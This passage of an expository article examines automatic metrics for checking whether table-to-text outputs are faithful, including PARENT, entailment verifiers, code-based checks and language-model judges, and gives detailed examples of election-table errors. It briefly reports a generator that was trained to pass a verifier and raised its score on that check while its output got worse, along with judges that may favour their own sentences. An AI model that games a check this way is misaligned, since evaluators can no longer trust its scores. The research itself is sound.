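PARENT's correlation also stayed high as the researchers varied the proportion of divergent references in the test set, whereas BLEU's changed a lot. Surprisingly, BLEU's correlation on the 13 versions was lowest when no references were divergent. Those references tended to leave out much of the infobox, so BLEU penalised models for including correct information that the workers liked.

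The 0.838 correlation calls for caution. A correlation over four models can change a great deal if one model's scores change, and the value for the 13 versions has a standard error of about 0.12. The workers were also judging more than faithfulness. Removing recall against the table probably lowered the correlation so much partly because they wanted informative sentences. A model that covered more rows could therefore score higher on PARENT and be more popular with the workers without being more faithful.

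Results on other datasets are mixed. WebNLG's references match their inputs closely because people wrote them from the data. Across nine WebNLG systems, Dhingra and colleagues found that PARENT with co-occurrence had a correlation of 0.877 with ratings of whether the text matched the data's meaning, compared with 0.775 for BLEU. BLEU was slightly better at predicting ratings of grammar and fluency. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, repeated the WebNLG comparison and obtained 0.88 for PARENT and 0.77 for BLEU, but they warn that small changes can affect correlations over only nine systems. They also tested both scores on E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions, using overall quality ratings for 21 systems. PARENT's correlation with those ratings was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for BLEU.

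Evaluators sometimes report several reference-based scores. These scores mostly agree because they all measure similarity to the same references, so their agreement may not make the result more reliable. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.62 to 0.92 among such scores on WebNLG, but only 0.06 to 0.36 between them and a language model's judgements of faithfulness. Mistakes by the language model may account for some of that gap.

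### Comparing facts instead of words

Another way to use the table is to extract the facts from a sentence and look each one up. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, introduced this method for basketball reports. From a sentence about a game, their program might extract the fact that the Miami Heat scored 95 points, stored as an entity (Miami Heat), a type (points) and a value (95). Three scores follow from the extracted facts:

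- **Relation generation** is the share of the output's facts that are in the table.
- **Content selection** compares the output's facts with those extracted from the reference.
- **Content ordering** compares the order in which the output and the reference present their facts.

The extraction program was over 90% accurate and found about 60% of the facts that the table supported. But it relied on every basketball table having the same columns, and the rows in WikiBio's infoboxes vary. Dhingra and colleagues therefore trained a pointer-generator to reverse the usual task and generate the infobox from a biography's first sentence. Only 42.8% of the attribute-value pairs it produced were in the real infobox, and it recovered only 31.0% of the real pairs. Because the references were divergent, the model learned to produce unsupported rows, much as models trained in the usual direction learn to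 produce unsupported details.

Even so, one of the scores based on this program did nearly as well as PARENT. A variant of relation generation that also rewards covering the table had an average correlation of 0.758 with the workers' preferences, and on the 13 versions it matched PARENT's 0.763. Content selection used the same extraction program but compared the facts with the reference, and it averaged only 0.066. Using the table seems to have mattered far more than extracting facts accurately. Dhingra and colleagues still recommend PARENT because it doesn't require training an extraction program.

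### The right words in the wrong places

Word overlap checks whether a word appears somewhere in the table, not whether the table relates it to the other words as the sentence does. This affects even Dahlquist's reference, where "Seattle" counts as supported in "the Seattle band Silkworm", although the infobox lists Seattle as his birthplace, not as the band's home.

In a biography, most of the values belong to one person, so mix-ups are limited. An election table has several candidates with the same kinds of values. In the invented Millbrook election, Maria Ortiz received 5,210 votes and Thomas Hale received 4,990. Consider these two sentences:

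- Maria Ortiz received 5,210 votes and Thomas Hale received 4,990 votes.
- Maria Ortiz received 4,990 votes and Thomas Hale received 5,210 votes.

The second sentence swaps the totals, which reverses the result. Eight of the 11 words in each sentence are in the table: the two candidates' names, the two totals, and "votes" twice. The word-overlap support is therefore 8/11, or 0.73, for both sentences.

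Comparing longer word sequences doesn't separate the true sentence from the false one, because corresponding sequences overlap equally with the table. For example, "Ortiz received 5,210" and "Ortiz received 4,990" each have two of their three words in the table. *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints* (2020) introduced PARENT-T, a version of PARENT that ignores the reference. It uses the same word-overlap formula, so it gives both sentences the same score.

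Ordinary PARENT can notice the swap only through the reference. Suppose that the reference is identical to the true sentence, the highlighted cells are the two names and the two totals, and λ is 0.5. For ToTTo, Parikh, Wang and colleagues changed the table recall so that it covers only the highlighted cells, and the table below follows their version. It also includes two other true sentences for comparison:

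| Sentence | True? | Single-word support | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Ortiz received 5,210 votes and Thomas Hale received 4,990 votes | Yes | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Thomas Hale received 4,990 votes and Maria Ortiz received 5,210 votes | Yes | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Maria Ortiz received 4,990 votes and Thomas Hale received 5,210 votes | No | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Maria Ortiz beat Thomas Hale by 5,210 votes to 4,990 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.09 |

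Swapping the totals lowers the score by 0.15, hardly more than the 0.11 lost by putting Hale first. Every word and every pair of adjacent words in the false sentence also occurs in the reference, so only the three- and four-word sequences lower its score. The last sentence is faithful but shares no three-word sequence with the reference. The program replaces the two zero recalls with 0.00001, which brings the geometric mean close to zero. ToTTo's three references make such a low score less likely, but their wording is often similar.

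Word overlap with the table cannot detect that "won" has been replaced with "lost". In "Maria Ortiz won with 5,210 votes", four of the six words are in the table, so the support is 0.67. Changing "won" to "lost" leaves the support at 0.67 because neither verb is in any cell. PARENT can catch this error only through the reference. If the reference contains "won", PARENT gives "lost" a lower score, but it does the same to a correct alternative such as "succeeded". The co-occurrence estimate might give "won" and "lost" different values, but it learns them from other tables and would favour the same verb for Hale as for Ortiz.

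Wiseman and colleagues' paper contains a real example of swapped values. Its sample report begins "The Atlanta Hawks defeated the Miami Heat, 103 - 95", but the table next to it gives the Heat 103 points and the Hawks 95. The report also gives Miami 7 wins and 15 losses, which is the Hawks' record in the table. Someone probably mislabelled the two rows. Measuring word overlap with the table would not detect the mismatch, because both teams and both scores appear there.

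A program that extracted the Hawks' 103 points as a fact would find the mismatch, because it would look for 103 in the Hawks' row. Dhingra and colleagues' version would miss votes given to the wrong candidate in an election table. It extracts attributes and values without an entity, since an infobox describes only one person, and "Votes: 5,210" is in the Millbrook table whichever candidate the sentence gives those votes to. Liu and colleagues' count of unsupported entities would also miss two swapped values, since every name and number would still match the table.

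Efimov-Zhang and colleagues describe putting the right items in the wrong positions as a common failure of models, and they include swapped subjects and objects when they train a model to detect errors.

### Why a score can rank models well but misjudge sentences

Dhingra and colleagues also tested how often each score preferred the same sentence in a pair as a worker did. Guessing would agree with the worker 50% of the time. BLEU agreed 55.6% of the time, PARENT with word overlap 59.8%, and PARENT with co-occurrence 60.6%. Only one worker judged each pair, and another might have chosen differently, so even an ideal score couldn't have reached 100%. Still, a score with a correlation of 0.838 across models beat guessing by only about ten percentage points on individual pairs.

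Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose a score measures each sentence's quality with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.2, and one model's sentences are always better than another's by 0.02. On a single table, the better sentence gets the higher score only about 53% of the time. Over 1,100 tables, the random errors largely cancel out, and the better model gets the higher average score about 99% of the time.

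But averaging over many tables removes only random scoring errors. If a model often swaps vote totals, word overlap misses the mistake every time, however many tables the model is tested on. PARENT can still rank models correctly if the models that make more of these mistakes also make more of the ones it can detect, such as naming a band that isn't in the infobox. That may often be true on WikiBio, but it is much less safe to assume for ToTTo's politics tables, where models mostly misdescribed the facts they had been given.

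PARENT scores did not reflect a difference in faithfulness between two of ToTTo's original baselines, a BERT-to-BERT model pretrained only on books and one pretrained on books and Wikipedia. Both scored 52.6 overall, and on tables with unfamiliar headers they scored 46.7 and 46.8 respectively. Yet human raters found 74.2% of the books-only model's sentences on those tables faithful, compared with 66.6% of the other model's, a statistically significant difference.

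How well a score seems to work on individual sentences also depends on which outputs it is tested on. *Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) compared automatic scores with human ratings of whether each text correctly represented its data. On WebNLG, the correlation was 0.64 for PARENT and 0.51 for BLEU. On the outputs of three models for 200 WikiBio infoboxes, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.08 respectively, and neither was statistically significant. WebNLG's inputs are about a tenth of the size of WikiBio's, and its outputs came from ten systems of varied quality. The WikiBio models were all fluent and differed in smaller ways, as good models do today.

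A more direct test is to introduce a known error and see whether the score falls. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, did this for 25 automatic scores on six kinds of text generation. They made 34 types of change, such as replacing a name, altering a birth year or adding "not", asked 15 annotators how much each change damaged the text, and compared the drop in the annotators' ratings with the drop in each score. BLEURT and BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare an output's words with those of the reference, were among the scores that correlated best with human ratings. But on translations, both fell much less than the annotators' ratings when the researchers changed a name or number or reversed the meaning. On data-to-text outputs, most scores did not detect added random text or missing names.

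Anyone who plans to use an automatic score on election tables can run the same kind of test without new human ratings. A short program can take correct sentences, swap the candidates' totals and replace "won" with "lost". It should also make harmless changes, such as putting the other candidate first, because a score that falls equally for both kinds of change isn't measuring faithfulness.

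## Can entailment models, programs and language models judge support?

Word overlap doesn't show whether a sentence gives Maria Ortiz her own vote total or Thomas Hale's. Checking that requires interpreting the sentence and comparing it with the right table cells. Researchers have tried to automate this with entailment models, programs that run on the table, and language models that follow written annotation instructions.

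### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Most such models have learned from pairs of ordinary sentences that people had labelled. An evaluator can apply one to a table in four steps:

1. Write the table, or only its highlighted cells, as a single line of text. This linearised input is the premise.
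2. Use the generated sentence as the hypothesis.
3. Have the model assign probabilities to three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. The probabilities add up to 1.
4. Average the entailment probability over all the test sentences.

For the Millbrook election, the premise might be "candidate: Maria Ortiz | votes: 5,210 | candidate: Thomas Hale | votes: 4,990". A good model would label "Ortiz received 5,210 votes" as entailment, "Ortiz received 4,990 votes" as contradiction and "Ortiz was re-elected" as neutral. The contradiction label therefore corresponds to intrinsic errors and the neutral label to extrinsic errors. To find omissions, the evaluator has to swap the premise and hypothesis, as Dušek and Kasner do.

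*Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023) used the same technique to clean the training data for a system that describes charts.

The premise given to an entailment model has to contain everything that counts as support. If it leaves out the page title, the model will reject a correct sentence that uses the title.

### What the diffusion study measured

*A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* scored outputs for 500 ToTTo tables in this way. The researchers put 0, 1, 3, 5 or 10 examples in each prompt. Each example was a similar table from the training data with its reference sentence. They also fine-tuned the diffusion model LLaDA on 5,000 ToTTo pairs.

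| Examples in the prompt | LLaDA: BLEU | LLaDA: entailment | Fine-tuned LLaDA: BLEU | Fine-tuned LLaDA: entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 0.78 | 12.1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 21.5 | 0.62 | 24.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 21.8 | 0.62 | 23.3 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 0.52 | 23.9 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 20.7 | 0.57 | 22.0 | 0.55 |

As the number of examples in LLaDA's prompt rose from zero to five, its sentences became more like the references, but the table supported them less. Fine-tuning produced the highest BLEU score but did not improve support. With one example in the prompt, support was much worse after fine-tuning, but with five or ten examples, the fine-tuned and original models were about equal.

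However, the figures don't show that examples or fine-tuning make a model less faithful on ToTTo as its creators designed it. The premise was the highlighted cells, apparently without the page title. One input gives only the year 1987, the film *Irupatham Noottandu* and the role of Sagar alias Jacky, while the reference names Mohanlal as the actor. Another input begins with "Argentine films of 1950", which could be the page title or a header inside the table.

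A sentence that correctly named Mohanlal would therefore count as unsupported, which is right because the model had not received the title either. But the titles were also missing from the examples in the prompt and from the fine-tuning data. Many examples must have paired a table that lacked a name with a sentence that contained one, so LLaDA may have learned from them that a description should name someone. Repeating the experiment with the page title in both the prompt and the premise would show how much of the fall from 0.78 to 0.52 remains.

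The probabilities for contradiction fit this explanation. With one example in the prompt, they averaged 0.013 for LLaDA and 0.068 for the fine-tuned version. If the entailment model used the usual three labels, most of the difference in support between the two versions came from neutral sentences, which add something the input doesn't mention.

However, the entailment model sometimes treated additions as contradictions. For *Irupatham Noottandu*, LLaDA named Sivaji Ganesan as the actor and the fine-tuned version named Suresh Rajikumar. The entailment model gave both sentences a contradiction probability above 0.999, although the input names no actor.

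The researchers also labelled 30 outputs from each of four models by hand, using the prompts with three examples:

| | Average entailment | Rated faithful | Wrong entity | Off topic | Other unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.30 | 0% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-Neo | 0.31 | 0% | 14% | 30% | 20% |
| LLaDA | 0.62 | 47% | 23% | 10% | 40% |
| Fine-tuned LLaDA | 0.53 | 27% | 40% | 10% | 37% |

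LLaDA ranks first and its fine-tuned version second on both entailment scores and human ratings. But GPT-2 averaged 0.30 on entailment even though people accepted none of its sentences, so the average can't be read as the percentage of sentences that are faithful. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-2 scored 0.52, the same as LLaDA with five. It may have been repeating parts of its input, which an entailment model would score as supported. Entailment scores need to be paired with a separate measure of coverage, which this study didn't include.

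The hand labels are only a rough guide. LLaDA's percentages add up to 120%, so some outputs probably had more than one label, but GPT-2's add up to 90%. GPT-Neo's 14% doesn't correspond to any whole number of outputs out of 30. The models are also small or old, from GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to LLaDA with 8 billion, so the results are weak evidence about today's large models.

### Verifiers trained on tables

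An entailment model trained only on prose may not be able to read a table, let alone count its rows. *TabFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) provides training data for these skills, with 118,275 statements about 16,573 Wikipedia tables, each labeled "entailed" or "refuted".

Paid workers first wrote true statements. Some simply restated a row, and others required counting, comparing or finding a maximum. Workers then rewrote true statements to make them false, keeping the length and style without simply adding "not". In a final check, workers discarded 18% of the true statements and 27% of the false ones as ambiguous or faulty. One table lists California's races for the US House of Representatives. It supports "John E. Moss and Phillip Burton are both re-elected" and refutes the same sentence with George Paul Miller in place of Burton, because Miller lost renomination.

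Chen and colleagues left a neutral label out of TabFact because workers didn't agree on when to use it and easily confused it with "refuted". This makes the dataset cleaner, but a claim that the table neither supports nor contradicts, such as "Ortiz was re-elected" for the Millbrook table, has no correct label. A verifier trained on TabFact therefore learns to detect altered facts but not added ones. It should work better on ToTTo's politics tables, where models mostly misdescribed their input, than on WikiBio, where they mostly added details.

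The first verifiers were weak. Table-BERT, an entailment model, correctly judged 65.1% of the test statements, while guessing would get about 50%. Its accuracy was 79.1% on simple statements and 58.2% on complex ones. People scored 92.1% on a smaller sample.

Table-BERT's accuracy depended heavily on the format of the table. It reached 65.1% when the premise read like English, as in "row one's game is 51; the date is February", but only 50.4% when the premise listed the same cells with just separators between them. Reports of entailment scores for tables should therefore include the exact format of the premise.

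The other early verifier searched combinations of about 50 functions, such as "count" and "max", for a small program that expressed the statement, then ran that program on the table. It was right 65.0% of the time, but often for the wrong reason. In a sample of statements, it identified the right names and numbers 58% of the time, and its search found a correct program in 51% of those cases. So a correct program was available for about 30% of statements (0.58 × 0.51). A verifier that got those right and guessed on the rest would also score about 65% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5).

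### Sentences that require counting

In *Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) turned part of TabFact into a generation task called LogicNLG. They kept the true statements that required reasoning, about 37,000 sentences for 7,392 tables. Given a medal table, a model should produce sentences such as "Canada obtained the most gold medals" instead of restating a cell.

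Looking up extracted facts in the table doesn't work for sentences that compare or add up cells. No cell contains "the most". An extraction program would also reject the true sentence "Colombia has 4 medals in total", because the 4 is a sum across columns and doesn't appear in the table.

Chen and colleagues therefore scored outputs with Table-BERT and with a program-based verifier. They tested both on pairs of sentences, one true and the other made false by a worker who changed as few words as possible. Table-BERT was right 65% of the time and the program-based verifier 60%.

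Errors of that size can greatly distort a model's score. Let p be the proportion of a model's sentences that are really supported, s the proportion of supported sentences that the verifier accepts, and f the proportion of unsupported sentences that it wrongly accepts. Then

score = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Table-BERT accepted 76.4% of the best model's sentences, but people found only slightly more than 20% of them fully correct. Even if Table-BERT accepted every correct sentence, it must also have accepted about 70% of the others ((0.764 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.705). Some of those were partly correct, but the score still doesn't estimate how often the model was right. Chen and colleagues defend the score as a way to compare models, because models that people judged better also tended to score higher.

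Even that use becomes risky once a model is trained to pass the verifier's check. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a generator for passing the program-based check, its score on that check rose from 44.7% to 45.5%, but its Table-BERT score fell from 74.6% to 73.3% and people found more nonsense in its output.

Researchers now usually score sentences generated for LogicNLG with TAPAS and TAPEX, two newer verifiers trained on TabFact. TAPAS is a version of BERT that also represents each word's row and column. TAPEX was first trained to predict the results of database queries, which involve filtering, counting and comparing. The score is the percentage of generated sentences that the verifier labels as entailed.

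TAPAS counts an empty output as correct, while TAPEX counts it as not entailed (Onderková, Plátek and colleagues, 2025, *FreshTab*). In one *FreshTab* experiment, the reasoning model Magistral returned nothing 11% of the time and scored 83.0% on TAPAS and 79.2% on TAPEX. Without the empty outputs, the scores would be about 81% and 89%, so TAPEX seemed stricter but was actually more lenient. Neither verifier's scores correlated with human judgements above 0.12, compared with 0.53 for a language-model judge.

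### Turning a statement into code

Programs count more reliably than neural networks do, provided that someone translates the statement correctly. In 2019 that required a search through thousands of possible programs. A language model can now write the program directly, as in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*:

1. A language model receives a table and writes 20 statements about it, using words such as "all", "some", "most", "no" and "if".
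2. The same model receives the statements and the column headers, but not the cells, and writes a Python function for each statement.
3. A computer runs the functions on the full table, and each returns "true" or "false" with a short explanation.

Because the model doesn't see the cells in the second step, it can't fit the code to the answer it expects. It has to express the meaning of the statement. For "most", the definition is

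most R are S if |R ∩ S| > ½ |R|

where R is the set of rows that the statement is about, S is the set of rows with the stated property, and the vertical bars give the number of rows in a set. If R is the candidates and S is the rows with more than 5,000 votes, "most candidates received more than 5,000 votes" is false for Millbrook, because one out of two isn't more than half.

The researchers checked 2,400 statements by hand and agreed with the code on 91.2% of them. In 172 of the 211 disagreements, the code had rejected a true statement. Agreement was 79.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the four models tested, and 97.5% for GPT-OSS 120B, the strongest.

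Most of the translation errors they describe came from Llama 8B. Its code rejected "most employees have a performance rating of 4.0 or higher" because one employee had 3.8, as if "most" meant "all". It also rejected the statement that some farm grows corn with less than 645 kg of fertiliser because one corn farm used 611 kg, although that farm makes the statement true. Some functions returned "false" even after finding no violations of a rule.

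The researchers treat the code's verdicts as a conservative estimate, since it rejects more true statements than it accepts false ones. This holds for Llama 8B, but there is too little evidence to say whether it holds for GPT-OSS 120B. The published percentages imply that only 21 of the 600 statements checked for that model were false, and that the code accepted one of them. The 97.5% figure therefore shows mainly that the code accepts true statements. Measuring how well it catches false ones would require testing it on many more of them, which could be made by swapping values in true statements.

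The tables were also much tidier than Wikipedia's. GPT-5.5 generated 100 of them, each with 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns, under instructions not to put commas or percentage signs in numbers. The prompt for Llama 8B recommends a Python command that replaces anything it can't convert to a number with a missing value. The comma in Millbrook's "5,210" would cause that, and the code could then reject "both candidates received more than 4,000 votes". Removing commas first solves that problem, but merged cells, footnotes and cells such as "5,210 (51.1%)" need separate fixes. Even on the tidy tables, each model failed to produce statements or working code for between 5 and 22 of the 100, which were left out of that model's results.

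Many statements about elections are easy to check with code. "Ortiz received 220 more votes than Hale" takes a subtraction, and "Ortiz won a majority" takes a comparison with 50%. But to check "Ortiz won", the programmer has to decide what winning means. Code that looks for the most votes would be right for a mayoral race but wrong for an election decided by seats, such as Bulgaria's in 1901. "Narrowly" needs a threshold, which the table doesn't supply. "Was re-elected" needs a column that Millbrook's table doesn't have, and a function that can return only "true" or "false" can't report that the column is missing. A third answer, "not in the table", would keep additions separate from contradictions.

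### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge a sentence directly, given the table, the sentence and instructions much like those for human annotators. Onderková and colleagues asked both people and Llama 3.3 70B to look for claims that were incorrect, not checkable, misleading or otherwise problematic. Another approach splits the task into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text contains unsupported facts, and calculates a score from the answers.

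Malin and colleagues found that language-model judges usually agree with people better than other automatic scores do in summarisation, question answering and translation, but their review doesn't cover tables. The most detailed recent evidence on structured data comes from *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, which used WebNLG's short lists of facts. Two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, answered questions about outputs from several models. The researchers then checked 110 outputs from T5-large, which was fine-tuned for the task, and 110 from Nemotron-3-Ultra, a much larger model given only a prompt with three examples.

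| Fault found by people | Cases | Found by DeepSeek | Found by GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction or corrupted name or value | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Omission (T5-large only) | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Plausible addition | 12 | 1 | 1 at most |

The judges were good at finding contradictions and omissions but missed nearly all the additions. This changed the comparison between the models, because all of Nemotron's unfaithful content in the human sample consisted of additions. In that sample, people found unfaithful content in 14 of T5-large's outputs and 9 of Nemotron's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the full test set, GLM found problems in 12.1% of T5-large's outputs and only 3.5% of Nemotron's.

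GLM accepted 3 of T5-large's 14 unfaithful outputs, so f in the earlier formula was 0.21. It accepted all 9 of Nemotron's, so f was 1. A judge that is useful for one model can therefore be useless for another, so an evaluator needs a human-labelled sample from every model compared. The samples here are small, and the person who settled disputed labels could see the judges' explanations, which may have made the judges look better than they were.

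Both judges worked with step-by-step reasoning turned off, which may have made them less accurate. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 12 claim-checking tasks, mostly against text documents. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 84.4 with reasoning and 76.8 without it. The paper also introduced a checker with only 8 billion parameters that outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 on average. The checker was trained to count a claim as hallucinated if the document can't verify it, even if nothing contradicts it, which is the rule needed for judging additions. Nobody appears to have tested it on ToTTo or WikiBio.

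Judges do better when they have the right answer to compare with. In *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (2025), a language model graded answers to questions about tables by comparing each one with a known correct answer. It recognised 95.8% of the correct answers and 98% of the incorrect ones. Those figures don't apply to table descriptions, because many different sentences can be faithful to the same table and the judge has to check each one against the cells.

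Two judges that both overlook plausible additions would agree just as well as two accurate ones, so agreement isn't evidence that either is right. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) nonetheless cites agreement between two judges as support for using such judges, reporting that their scores had a correlation of 0.67 for individual outputs and 0.96 for whole systems.

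A judge may also be more lenient towards sentences it wrote itself. Onderková and colleagues calculated the correlation between each judge's verdicts and people's, separately for each model whose sentences it judged:

| Judge | Gemma's sentences | Llama's sentences | Qwen's sentences | DeepSeek's sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
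| Qwen 2.5 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

They chose Llama as their main judge partly because it showed no bias towards its own sentences. But a correlation can't establish that. If Llama raised the score of each of its own sentences by the same amount, it would still rank them in the same order, so the correlation wouldn't change. A better test would compare Llama's average score for each model with people's average score for that model. If Llama overrates its own sentences by ten points and other models' by two, it is biased.

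## What goes wrong when cells in an election table are missing or ambiguous?

Annotators, entailment models and language-model judges all compare a sentence with a table, but the input to the model that wrote the sentence may not match that table. In ToTTo's election tables, the input sometimes gives a candidate's name without a vote share, or a number under a header that is just a symbol. In *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter fixed such inputs by hand and checked whether the models' errors disappeared.

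### Three kinds of gap

Suppose that a model has to describe the invented Millbrook election, which Maria Ortiz won by 5,210 votes to Thomas Hale's 4,990, but its input doesn't clearly give Ortiz's total. There are three possible reasons:

| What happened to the cell | What a faithful writer could do |
|---|---|
| The total is in the table, but no annotator highlighted it, so the model didn't receive it | Look it up if the full table is available, and otherwise leave it out |
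| Wikipedia's editors left the cell blank | Leave the total out, or say that the table doesn't give one |
| The cell is there, but its meaning is unclear | Report only what is clear |

A cell may be blank because the editors didn't know the number or because the column doesn't apply to that row, so a blank doesn't mean zero. Sometimes a writer can calculate the missing number from other cells. If the table gave 10,200 votes in total and listed only two candidates, a writer could subtract Hale's 4,990 and get Ortiz's 5,210.

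*Auto-Fill* (2026) describes a tool that predicts missing table values and makes no suggestion when its evidence is weak. Its high-precision setting aims for 90% of the suggested values to be right. That may be good enough for a spreadsheet whose owner checks each suggestion, but a sentence that stated a predicted value as fact would go beyond its source.

The input format can hide a gap from the model. If a program passes on only the highlighted cells, the other cells do not appear in the linearised input. A blank cell may appear only as two consecutive separators. *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (2026) describes a case where a model overlooked blank cells and matched values to the wrong headers. Code that read the same data as a structured table matched them correctly. In an older test from *Table-GPT* (2023), researchers removed one random cell from each of a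 set of complete tables. Even with column separators and worked examples in the prompt, a language model passed only 51% of the tests.

### The pilot study

Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter first trained T5-base on all of ToTTo's training examples and T5-large on 50,000 of them. They then checked both models' descriptions of the 754 politics tables in the development set:

| | T5-base | T5-large |
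|---|---|---|
| No error or omission | 358 (47%) | 450 (60%) |
| Omission but no error | 272 (36%) | 218 (29%) |
| At least one error | 124 (17%) | 86 (11%) |

An output with both an error and an omission counts only as an error, so the middle row understates how often the models left something out.

The researchers then examined the inputs behind the 210 faulty outputs. They found several kinds of fault:

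- cells that the sentence needed but the annotators hadn't highlighted
- several values in one cell
- election results written out as sentences
- very long tables with nested headers
- symbols or abbreviations in place of words
- lists of candidates, often with some of their votes missing

None of these categories is specifically for cells that Wikipedia's editors left blank, so the 2024 study is mainly about information the model didn't receive or couldn't interpret.

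### Cells that the model didn't receive

One table, shown here with its columns in a different order, gives the result of a 1996 election to the US House of Representatives:

| Candidate | Party | % | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleanor Holmes Norton (inc.) | Democratic | 90.00 | 134,996 |
| Sprague Simonds | Republican | 7.54 | 11,306 |

The highlighted cells included both names but only Simonds's party and share of the vote. With simpler separators, the model's input was:

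page title: 1996 United States House of Representatives election | candidate: Eleanor Holmes Norton (inc.) | party: Republican | candidate: Sprague Simonds | %: 7.54

The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrote that Norton "won with 7.54% of the vote" and that Simonds received 22.38%. It gave Simonds's share to Norton and invented one for Simonds, so the winner had a smaller share than the loser. When the researchers added Norton's party and her 90% share, the model reported both shares correctly.

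A writer working faithfully from the original input could have said that Simonds, a Republican, received 7.54% in an election in which the incumbent, Norton, also ran. The writer could not safely have worked out Norton's share by subtracting 7.54 from 100. That would have given 92.46%, but the two candidates' listed shares add up to only 97.54%, so some votes must have gone elsewhere.

The table for Minnesota Amendment 2, a referendum, shows that 53.84% voted "No" and 46.16% voted "Yes", but the highlighted cells left out those two words. T5-base wrote that 53.84% of voters had "approved" the amendment, and it gave 46.16% as the turnout. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also wrote that the majority was in favour, and it changed "Amendment 2" to "Management 2". Once the input included the two choices, all four models in the study got the result right.

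From the percentages alone, a writer could tell that the vote split 53.84% to 46.16%, but not which side won. "Approved" was a guess. For a referendum that passed, the same guess would have been right, and an annotator with the full table would have found no error, even though the model's input still didn't support the sentence. Error counts based on full tables can therefore miss unsupported claims that happen to be true.

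The type of error also depends on which source the output is checked against. "Approved" is an intrinsic error when checked against the full table, which contradicts it, but an extrinsic error when checked against the model's actual input, which neither supports nor contradicts it. The annotators in the 2024 study saw the full table, so many errors they marked as wrong words or numbers may have been guesses about missing cells.

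### Cells and headers with unclear meanings

A table of the 2014 US Senate elections puts all of a state's candidates in one cell. The Alaska cell lists Dan Sullivan, Mark Begich and two minor candidates, each followed by a party and a percentage. T5-base made two close races in this table look like landslides. It wrote that Sullivan defeated Begich "45.8% to 3.7%", but Sullivan had 48.0%, Begich had 45.8% and a Libertarian had 3.7%. For Virginia, it compared Mark Warner's 49.1% with another Libertarian's 2.4% and skipped Ed Gillespie, who had 48.3%.

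The smaller Llama 2 didn't mention either state and described the national result instead. It wrote that Republicans also took control of the House, which they already held.

The researchers moved each name, party and percentage into its own column and kept only the top two candidates in each state. Both models then described the results correctly, although T5-base mentioned only the winners. The original cell was hard for the models but not truly ambiguous. Each percentage comes straight after its candidate, so a person could have read it easily.

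A column header that is only a symbol is a more serious problem. In the results table for the 2012 Cardiff South and Penarth by-election, the column headed "±" gives the change in each party's share of the vote since the previous election. The Liberal Democrats received 10.8%, a fall of 11.5 percentage points. T5-large wrote that they "won 11.5% of the vote", and the larger Llama 2 wrote that they won the by-election "with a margin of -11.5%". Even a writer who didn't recognise the symbol could tell that a negative number isn't a share of the vote or a winning margin, and could have left it out.

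Spelling out the header helped less than the researchers suggest. T5-large then wrote that the party "lost by 11.5%", and the larger Llama 2 wrote that its candidate lost "by 11.5% of the vote compared to the previous election". The researchers count the Llama sentence as corrected, but it still presents a fall in the party's vote share as something like a margin of defeat. According to the study, symbols of this kind caused 5% of errors.

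Information can be missing even when the input includes every cell. A table of the 1914 Senate elections lists Coe Crawford, the Republican senator for South Dakota, as having "lost renomination" and Edwin Johnson, a Democrat, as the winner of the seat. It doesn't directly show who beat Crawford for the Republican nomination. Three of the four models wrote that he lost it to Johnson, although a Democrat couldn't have been the Republican nominee. They repeated the mistake after the researchers put the candidates' details in separate columns. A faithful writer could have said that Crawford lost renomination and Johnson won the election.

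### The losing candidate in the page title

Some election tables come from an article about one of the candidates. The models tended to make that person the winner.

Ling Ling Chang lost a 2016 race for the California State Senate to Josh Newman, by 49.6% to 50.4%. The original input left out Newman's share. Both T5 models wrote that Chang "defeated" him with 49.6% of the vote, and the larger Llama 2 model also wrote that she won. Once the researchers added the missing share, all three models gave the correct result.

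Chuck DeVore came third in a Republican primary for the US Senate. Again, the input gave the shares of only some candidates:

| Candidate | Real share | Larger Llama 2, original input |
|---|---|---|
| Carly Fiorina | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Tom Campbell | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Chuck DeVore | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Al Ramirez | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| Tim Kalemkarian | 0.8% | Not mentioned |

The model invented the shares for Campbell and Ramirez. Together with the two real ones, they add up to exactly 100%, so a reader who checked the total would find nothing wrong.

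When the input included every candidate's share of the vote, both Llama models named Fiorina as the winner. T5-base still wrote that DeVore "defeated" her. T5-large wrote that all four other candidates had defeated DeVore, including Kalemkarian, who received 0.8% of the vote.

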